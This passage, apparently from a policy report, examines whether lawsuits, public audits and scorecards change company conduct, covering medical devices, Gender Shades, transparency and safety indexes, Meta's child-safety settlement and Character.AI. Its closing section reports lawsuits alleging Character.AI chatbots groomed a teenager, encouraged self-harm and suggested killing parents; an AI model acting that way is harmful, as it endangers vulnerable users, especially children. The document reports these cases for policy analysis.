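The evidence on medical devices is more favourable to lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of suits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type in a given year. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered once it ended. The devices companies introduced during litigation seem to have been safer, because the share of their later problem reports involving death or injury was 21 percentage points lower. Companies also filed more safety-related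 patents.

Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the rate of injury per patient. Doctors may also have avoided using the devices under litigation on their sickest patients, which would make the new ones look safer than they were.

The legal process probably caused part of the delay. Plaintiffs can present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a case. An AI company might hesitate to fix a chatbot for the same reason, although waiting exposes it to new claims.

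The same study shows that plaintiffs depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers send reports of malfunctions and injuries to a database that the public couldn't see. More public reports about a device made litigation more likely, but more hidden reports did not. If the same is true for AI companies, a law that made them publish reports of safety incidents would also lead to more lawsuits.

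Many American states have made suing doctors less rewarding, which allows researchers to test whether care becomes less safe as a result. Five states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states that did not introduce caps. Jotwell reported that an early version of their study found a 10% to 15% rise in preventable injuries in the states with caps. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), also linked caps to more preventable harm.

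Most other research has not found that caps harm patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps had generally not made patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals tend to favour caps, but most of the results it lists are null. The two findings may be compatible, because several of the null results concern deaths, while the additional mistakes Zabinski and Black found were usually not fatal. They also found that care declined gradually, so studies that look only at the first years after a cap could miss the decline.

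Frakes and Jena's *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016) found no decline in care after states capped damages either, but it found signs that care improved when states held doctors to a higher clinical standard. Perhaps clear legal standards improve care more than larger penalties do. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from the 1980s in which executives said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but the same research found that liability often gave them no clear direction. A court that names a specific missing safeguard, such as age checks, may therefore influence other AI companies more than one that only awards a large sum.

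### Rosenberg's doubts and McCann's answer

Many people who sue AI companies want to change the whole industry, and political scientists have long disagreed about whether courts can bring about such broad change. Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts almost never can on their own, because judges can act only on rights that the law recognises, hesitate to defy the other branches of government, and have few means of enforcing their orders. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but ten years later little more than 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By the early 1970s about nine in ten did, after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the government began to withhold money from segregated schools.

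Michael McCann argued in *Rights at Work* (1994) that judging litigation only by its direct results in court misses much of its effect. He studied the campaign to raise pay in jobs held mostly by women to the level of comparable jobs held by men. Courts mostly rejected the campaign's legal theory, but activists used the lawsuits to recruit members, attract publicity and bargain with employers. In Washington State a union won at trial in 1983, lost on appeal in 1985 and still obtained a settlement worth about $100 million.

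Rosenberg objected that activists' own accounts are weak evidence that the lawsuits mattered, since the union might have won the raises through organising alone. This is fair, and it applies to any AI campaign whose leaders say a failed suit "raised awareness". A rise in membership or a new offer from the company soon after the filing would be better evidence.

Rosenberg and McCann partly agree. Rosenberg accepted that courts can help when someone else provides money or pressure, and McCann thought litigation worked only with a movement behind it. Rosenberg's argument applies less to ordinary injury cases, where a court can seize the money of a company that refuses to pay, than to cases where plaintiffs want judges to set safety policy for an entire industry.

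### Catastrophic and widely spread harm

Polinsky and Shavell think liability is easier to justify when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, would mostly fall on strangers. The argument for liability is therefore strongest for these harms, although the law is least able to impose it for them.

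Courts normally award damages only after someone has been hurt. Parents can sue a chatbot company over their child's death, but nobody can claim compensation for a pandemic that has not happened. Victims also have little reason to sue when each loses only a little. If an AI system costs a million people $20 each, hardly anyone will go to court alone, and they can sue as a group only if their claims are similar enough to combine.

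Causation is another obstacle. If criminals use a model to plan a cyberattack, its developer will answer that the criminals made their own choices and could have used a rival's model. Courts have faced a version of this problem with DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many of the daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Goldberg and Zipursky note that most state high courts have refused to extend this rule to products such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco.

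Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion would save society far more than it cost. But if the company is worth only $500 billion, its expected liability is at most $500 million, which is less than the price of the safeguard. Liability alone would not justify the expense, though the company's managers might still buy the safeguard because they don't want a catastrophe.

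When a company can't pay, victims may sue its suppliers. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Suppliers then began withdrawing from the implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for other kinds of implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted such suppliers from liability. It had already shielded the makers of old aircraft and set up a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawsuits get legislators' attention, but legislators may respond by protecting the industry. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI start-ups could face the same problem as the implant makers if large suppliers stop selling to the riskiest ones.

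As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate that risk, and the awards could exceed what the Supreme Court usually allows. An injunction avoids the problem of unpayable damages. The plaintiffs in the suit to halt frontier development want one, but they must persuade a judge to act before the catastrophe they fear has happened.

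## Public tests and scorecards of AI companies

A lawsuit over an unsafe product usually requires an injured person and a lawyer, and takes several years. Researchers can act sooner by testing products themselves and publishing the results, naming the companies. They can't force companies to respond, so they rely on managers wanting to avoid embarrassment or fearing that customers will switch to a rival with better results.

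### The Gender Shades audit

The closest thing to an experiment on this is Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software, which guesses traits such as a person's sex from a photograph. In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++.

Engineers usually checked such software against collections of photographs that showed mostly light-skinned men, and this could hide serious faults. If darker-skinned women made up 2% of a collection, software that got a third of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 45% of the faces were women's, and 46% belonged to people with darker skin. The researchers then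 worked out a separate error rate for each combination of sex and skin type:

$$\text{err}(S) = \frac{\text{faces in group } S \text{ that the software labelled with the wrong sex}}{\text{faces in group } S \text{ that the software detected}}$$

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, getting between 21% and 35% of them wrong. On lighter-skinned men the error was below 1%.

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies their results privately before making them public, as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. Because the audit covered several competitors, a company that did nothing risked looking worse than those that fixed the problem.

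In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), their paper on the results, reported that all three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and that their error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. The table shows the gap between each product's error on its worst group and on its best, in percentage points.

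| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the biggest improvements were for the group the audit had found to be worst served. Together with the table, this makes it likely that the audit had an effect.

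### What the follow-up can't rule out

The study's main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it has no baseline for its comparison group, unlike the study of Indonesian wages. The two companies could have started with higher error rates and improved as much as the audited companies did. That is hard to believe for Amazon. If its error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 percentage points, the smallest improvement among the three audited companies, it would have started at about 49%, nearly as bad as random guessing. Kairos would have started at about 40%, which is bad but possible.

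Even if Amazon did improve more slowly, the audit may not be the reason. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting facial recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit, so the extra companies were not a random sample. Kairos evidently knew about the problem but still had a high error rate six months after the news broke, so awareness alone was not enough to fix it.

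The dates also suggest that bad press was not the direct cause at IBM. The company released its new version 66 days after the private warning and only two weeks after the *New York Times* article, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results when she published the study. IBM must have done most of the work before the bad press. It may have been trying to fix the problem before the publicity, or it may already have been working on an update. Microsoft and Megvii took a little over six months, so the publicity had more time to influence them.

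The companies could also have tuned their software to do well on this test without making it much better in general. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their photographs, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, counting only cases where its software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

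Police want facial recognition software to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. A US government study later tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to fix its data by building a more diverse collection, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included.

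This was a favourable case for auditors. They could measure the fault with ordinary customer access, and the companies could apparently correct much of it by training on more varied photographs. The correction also made the products more accurate overall, so it probably helped sales. Most demands on frontier AI companies are harder to check and cost more to meet.

### Three rounds of the transparency index

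No one has repeated the Gender Shades comparison on frontier AI companies. The nearest equivalent is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an annual scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and was meant to encourage them to share more about how they build and release their models. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests.

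The score measures openness rather than safety, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak safeguard but earns nothing for a strong one it keeps secret.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the jump in the average score in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report and counted any new information in it. This new information added about 14 points to the average, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The new disclosures were still a real gain for the public. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published its first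 model card for its main model during the process and gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one point.

Companies scored in 2023 beat the newcomers by only one point in 2024. The gap should have been larger if poor scores in 2023 had pushed companies to open up, which suggests that asking companies directly achieved more than embarrassing them had. The comparison is rough, since newcomers could read the first index and prepare, and five of the 19 companies that the researchers approached did not submit reports.

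Most of the gain was lost by the 2025 round, when the average fell to 41 and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Part of the fall is again due to method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Anthropic did not submit a report, so the researchers compiled one from public sources, which probably lowered its score.

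Some companies did become more secretive, though. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years. Across all three rounds, the four frontier companies in the table lost an average of six points.

Wan and colleagues suggest that lawsuits are partly to blame for companies' secrecy. Copyright suits give companies a reason to hide what they trained their models on, and publishing risk tests may give future plaintiffs evidence. If so, lawsuits are counteracting the pressure from public scorecards to disclose more.

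The exceptions suggest that demand from business customers might work better. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which also sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and the public. Business customers want to know what they are buying, and in the 2024 round some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked for the information. Consumers have less use for it, so the makers of popular chatbots lose little by withholding it.

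### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes a broader scorecard with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure". Its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged.

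Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The best grade for plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities was a D+. Fortune (2025) had reported Ds and Fs in that category seven months earlier.

The grades have barely changed overall. Seven of the companies also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, and their average rose from 1.40 to 1.47 over the year, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The institute also altered some of the indicators, so a change this small does not mean much. xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65 and, for the first time, did not return the institute's survey. Meta and Google DeepMind each improved by about a quarter of a point and published fuller safety policies, but legal deadlines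 were approaching in Europe and the United States, so the grades may have had little influence on those policies.

These grades are informed opinions, and a different panel could reach different ones. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and one of them founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company can also get a better grade by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, neither of which makes its current models safer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims about themselves and has to assume their official reports are true.

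Companies have backed away from their most demanding commitment. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, a finding Axios put in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still kept the top grade. A ranking mostly measures companies against one another, so if all the leaders drop the same promise, none of them loses its position.

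### Checking the promises

Other researchers have asked whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on their safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

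The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy), with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. High scores can also mislead. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting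 children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The study can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices probably already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, some of what companies promised the White House was already their practice.

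The companies' safety frameworks are written policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These are more specific but still leave a lot open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best parts of every competitor's framework would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using policies that already exist.

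The researchers mainly criticized vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would decide. Several companies judged their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would let standards fall across the industry. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

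Vague wording makes it hard to detect when a company's practice departs from its stated policy, because critics can't show that the company broke a rule that left the choice to its managers. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI company violates its own safety framework. The fines should make companies take existing promises more seriously, but they may also lead company lawyers to keep new promises vague.

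OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows how much discretion a company can retain. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted its provisions by how firmly they bound the company and concluded that it did not strictly require any risk tests. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of a requirement as something nobody could work around, a standard that hardly any voluntary policy would meet. Their more serious finding is that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the company's internal safety advisers, subject to oversight by a board committee that the chief executive helped to lead. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to remove this power.

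### Google's late model card

Campaigners tried to hold Google to its promises to disclose safety information after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card on 25 March 2025. Google had agreed under the White House commitments to publish safety reports for all significant new models, and had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it managed severe risks. In response to early criticism, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available.

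Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's launch, and a fuller one later that month. Outside experts complained that the first card had too little detail to show what Google had tested. Wan and colleagues, who scored Gemini 2.5 for their index, did not count Google among the four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

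On 30 June members of PauseAI, a group better known for demanding a halt to developing more powerful models, protested about the delay outside Google DeepMind's London office. In late August the group released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, from the Commons and the Lords, accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, which would end the exception for "experimental" releases. Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

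Both sides had a reasonable argument, because the promises did not say exactly when a report was due. But a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model, and calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk to its users.

Google has since published model cards more promptly. It released the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of the model's launch, 1 August 2025, and did the same for Gemini 3 Pro that November. The August card came four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The protest and the criticism in April remain possible causes. The November card may also have been a response to a new California law, which would require large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model from January 2026. European rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August, but they require little public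 disclosure, so they are a weaker explanation.

If Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as it said, publishing the model card earlier would have informed outsiders sooner but would not by itself have changed the model. It could have made the model safer only if someone had spotted a gap in the tests and Google had then delayed the release or added a safeguard. Google has shown no public sign of doing either in response to the dispute.

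## The state lawsuits against Meta over harm to children

American state attorneys general can force companies to act, unlike the British parliamentarians who criticised Google's late model card. In August 2026, the attorneys general won a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. The Alabama Attorney General's Office called it the largest state consumer-protection settlement in history outside tobacco. The case is about social media, but Meta also builds frontier AI models, and eight states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The case also allows a comparison between what Meta did voluntarily under pressure and what it accepted once a court could enforce the terms.

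### The leak and the children's Instagram

In early 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May, 44 attorneys general urged it to abandon the plan, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Facebook continued with the plan. On 14 September the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied before leaving. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook paused work on the children's version 13 days later, just before a Senate hearing on the research.

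The leak very probably caused the pause. Companies seldom shelve a product they have been defending in public, and four months of objections from the attorneys general had not persuaded the company to pause. Pausing also cost Meta little, because the product did not yet exist.

The research was weaker than the headlines suggested. The one-in-three figure covered girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and it came from asking them how they thought Instagram affected them, which can't establish cause. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. But besides trying to prove that Instagram makes teenagers ill, the states could argue that Meta had misled the public about what it knew, and the internal documents were much better evidence for that. When the case settled, the attorney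 general of Washington, D.C., was still citing Meta's own research, News From The States reported.

A group of attorneys general opened an investigation two months after the leak. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and nine attorneys general filed suits in their own states, according to PBS. The states accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading families about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

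### Teen Accounts and the tests of them

Meta responded to the 2023 suits by saying that it had already introduced more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families. With so many releases, the timing of most of them is weak evidence that lawsuits prompted them.

Instagram took a larger step on 17 September 2024, when it began moving teenagers to Teen Accounts. These accounts were private by default, limited who could message teenagers, filtered sensitive content and muted notifications overnight. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

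Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents Teen Accounts as a result of years of listening to parents and experts, but there are other possible explanations. When Meta launched the product, the state suits were eleven months old, and a House committee was due to consider the Kids Online Safety Act the next day. The Senate had passed the bill overwhelmingly in July. The bill may well explain the launch date, but it is less likely to explain the whole product, which Meta must have started building months earlier.

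A filing in the related private lawsuits, made public in November 2025, makes it harder to believe that Meta would have done all this anyway. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019, but that the company held back after its growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year. Meta said that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotations. It had also made new accounts private for under-16s in July 2021, before the leak. If the allegation is right, though, Meta knew about the safeguard for five years before applying it to all teenagers, and delayed for commercial reasons. Outside pressure is the obvious explanation for why it eventually made the change despite the expected loss of users, though nobody can say how much was due to the suits and how much to Congress.

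In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, joined academic researchers and child-safety groups in publishing tests of how well Teen Accounts worked. They set up accounts posing as teenagers and adults and tried to get round each of 47 Instagram safety features for teenagers, as a real user might.

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
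| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |

The test accounts still got search suggestions related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. It also said that teenagers with the new protections had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

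Both accounts could be accurate. A filter that misses some harmful posts can still reduce how many a typical teenager sees, and the testers measured whether features could fail, not how often they did. They also counted minor settings the same as major ones and included tools that Meta had withdrawn. Béjar is a committed critic who later testified for the states. But outsiders couldn't inspect the data behind Meta's figures, and a parent who reads that a feature blocks a certain kind of message will reasonably expect it to do so. At the very least, Meta had announced many protections that its product didn't reliably provide.

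### The trials of 2026

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The Los Angeles damages were about $6 million, trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Twenty-nine states were in the case, according to *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026), and the first trial covered the claims of four of them. Béjar was the first witness. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began testifying on 25 August, and Meta settled the next day, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify.

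TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* put the potential penalty at $1.4 trillion, enough to bankrupt the company. In the calculation that Harrison and Scorse applied to factory owners, even a 1.3% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $18.2 billion, more than the most Meta could owe under the settlement. But a judge was unlikely to impose the full sum, so Meta was probably more worried about further testimony, a smaller but still very large verdict, and the effect of that verdict on the remaining cases. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also pointed to a pending California bill.

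The cause of Meta's agreement to block overnight use is much clearer than the cause of Teen Accounts. Meta could have blocked it at any time in the previous two years, but it agreed to do so in the second week of a trial, in a document that exists only because the states sued.

Advocates also claim some credit. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls the deal the product of years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general. That seems a fair description of the sequence of events, since the leak supplied evidence and helped prompt the investigation, but only the states could threaten penalties on this scale.

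The judge entered the agreement as a court order on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land (2026). The order came almost three years after the states sued and just under five years after the *Journal* published the leaked research, a longer period than ChatGPT had existed. A child who was 13 at the time of the leak was 17 or 18 by then.

### What Meta has to change

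The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, which was not part of the joint suit, announced its own settlement the same day for more than $1 billion, with a similar two-hour limit and stricter age checks (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The $18 billion total in some headlines combines the two settlements.

The table compares Teen Accounts, as Meta launched them, with the multistate agreement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) is the main source for the new terms.

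| | Teen Accounts (2024) | Settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder to leave after an hour, which teenagers could ignore | Access stops after two hours unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | Notifications muted from 10pm to 7am | Notifications blocked for the same hours, and no access from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| School day | No special limit | Notifications blocked from 8am to 3pm in term time |
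| Like counts | Teenagers could choose to hide them | Hidden by default |
| Age checks | Meta chose the methods and targets | Meta must meet set accuracy thresholds within a year |
| Outside oversight | None required | An independent auditor and a committee of states |
| Duration | As long as Meta wished | Ten years for most terms |

Meta must also ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their personal data to choose posts, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The last target is precise, like the deadlines for cage-free eggs, but it measures speed, so a quick but wrong response would presumably count.

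The product changes apply only in the United States, and most are due within six months, by late February 2027. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that even Meta's critics acknowledge the changes go further on child safety than the company ever has.

The binding terms are stricter than the voluntary ones mostly where safety measures reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps. Meta had voluntarily reminded teenagers to stop scrolling, but it did not make them stop until the states had taken it to court. This is unsurprising for a company that sells advertising, and it suggests that voluntary promises are most likely to fall short where a safeguard works by reducing use.

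### Terms that depend on rivals

Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if competitors accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers and take on comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix list those competitors as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, but in the statement Scientific American reported, Meta mentioned only YouTube and TikTok. If the competitors agree, Meta's daily limit falls from two hours to one, and the overnight block grows to cover 10pm to 7am.

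Meta is publicly urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the terms, even though this would cost Meta another $5 billion. A company that restricts its own users alone risks losing them to competitors, and Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The clause protects Meta from having to impose the tightest limits while its rivals do not. It also gives Meta a reason to want stricter rules for everyone, which helps the states.

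The same argument is a good reason to doubt that a two-hour limit on Instagram will do much for teenagers' health on its own. If they spend a third hour on TikTok instead, they may be no better off, even though Meta has complied fully.

Rivals have little reason to accept limits voluntarily, since refusing brings them users and saves them money. They would have to fear being sued themselves. Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* describes the agreement as a benchmark for settlements with other social media companies, and TikTok has also settled with Alabama, a sign that the pressure is spreading. A deal with one state is presumably far too little to trigger Meta's stricter limits.

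### A real constraint or a cost of doing business

The money alone will not hurt Meta much. It puts its guaranteed payments, apparently including those to Texas, at about $12.7 billion over ten years. That is roughly $1.3 billion a year, which Meta took in every two or three days in 2025. Paying slowly also makes the bill smaller. If Meta pays in ten equal yearly instalments and could otherwise earn 5% on the money, the present value is

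$$1.27 \times \frac{1 - 1.05^{-10}}{0.05} \approx 9.8 \text{ billion dollars}$$

This is close to the roughly $10 billion legal expense that Meta expected to record, according to Kerr County Lead. A company could consider that worth paying to end most of the states' claims without admitting wrongdoing.

The product terms matter more, and critics have objected to several of them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. Béjar objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law also sues technology companies, thought the agreement relied too much on parents. Parents can lift the main limits, so the effect depends partly on how many do, which nobody yet knows.

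*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson 2026) reports that some observers thought the states had won restrictions that would not have survived a free-speech challenge if a law or a court had imposed them. For campaigners this is an advantage of settling, because a company can agree to more than a legislature could demand. But the deal also raises a constitutional objection, because teenagers have free-speech rights too and took no part in negotiating it.

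For enforcement, Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an auditor, who will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social media, welcomed the outside check but pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the states to act on any problems the auditor reports.

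Meta has violated a binding order before. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to stop deceiving users about their privacy and to submit to outside assessments for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order. The fine came seven years after the agreement, but a voluntary promise would have been much harder to punish.

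The new order is easier to enforce in some respects, because its main terms are specific. For example, from late February anyone with a test account should be able to check whether Instagram shuts a teenager out after two hours. Meta will probably comply with terms like that one. The age checks are a bigger worry, because a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult escapes every limit in the agreement. Outsiders can't estimate how many such teenagers there are without the data that will go to the auditor.

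## Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Like Meta, Character.AI has difficulty telling children from adults, and it has made a bigger promise that depends on doing so accurately. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main product, within four weeks. No court had ordered this, and none of the families suing the company had yet won or settled a case. A year later Character.AI was bankrupt, and attorneys general were trying to stop a buyer from undoing the ban.

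### The chatbots and the first suits

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 and released its app in September 2022. Users pick or create a character, and a language model answers in that role for as long as they continue the conversation. The characters have included celebrities, cartoon figures and self-styled therapists and doctors. The app had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The *Complaint* also quotes Shazeer recalling in 2023 that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

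Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and its financial backer, Google. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the product had caused her son's breakdown and death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). In December two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one of their children to self-harm and had suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. More families sued in September 2025.

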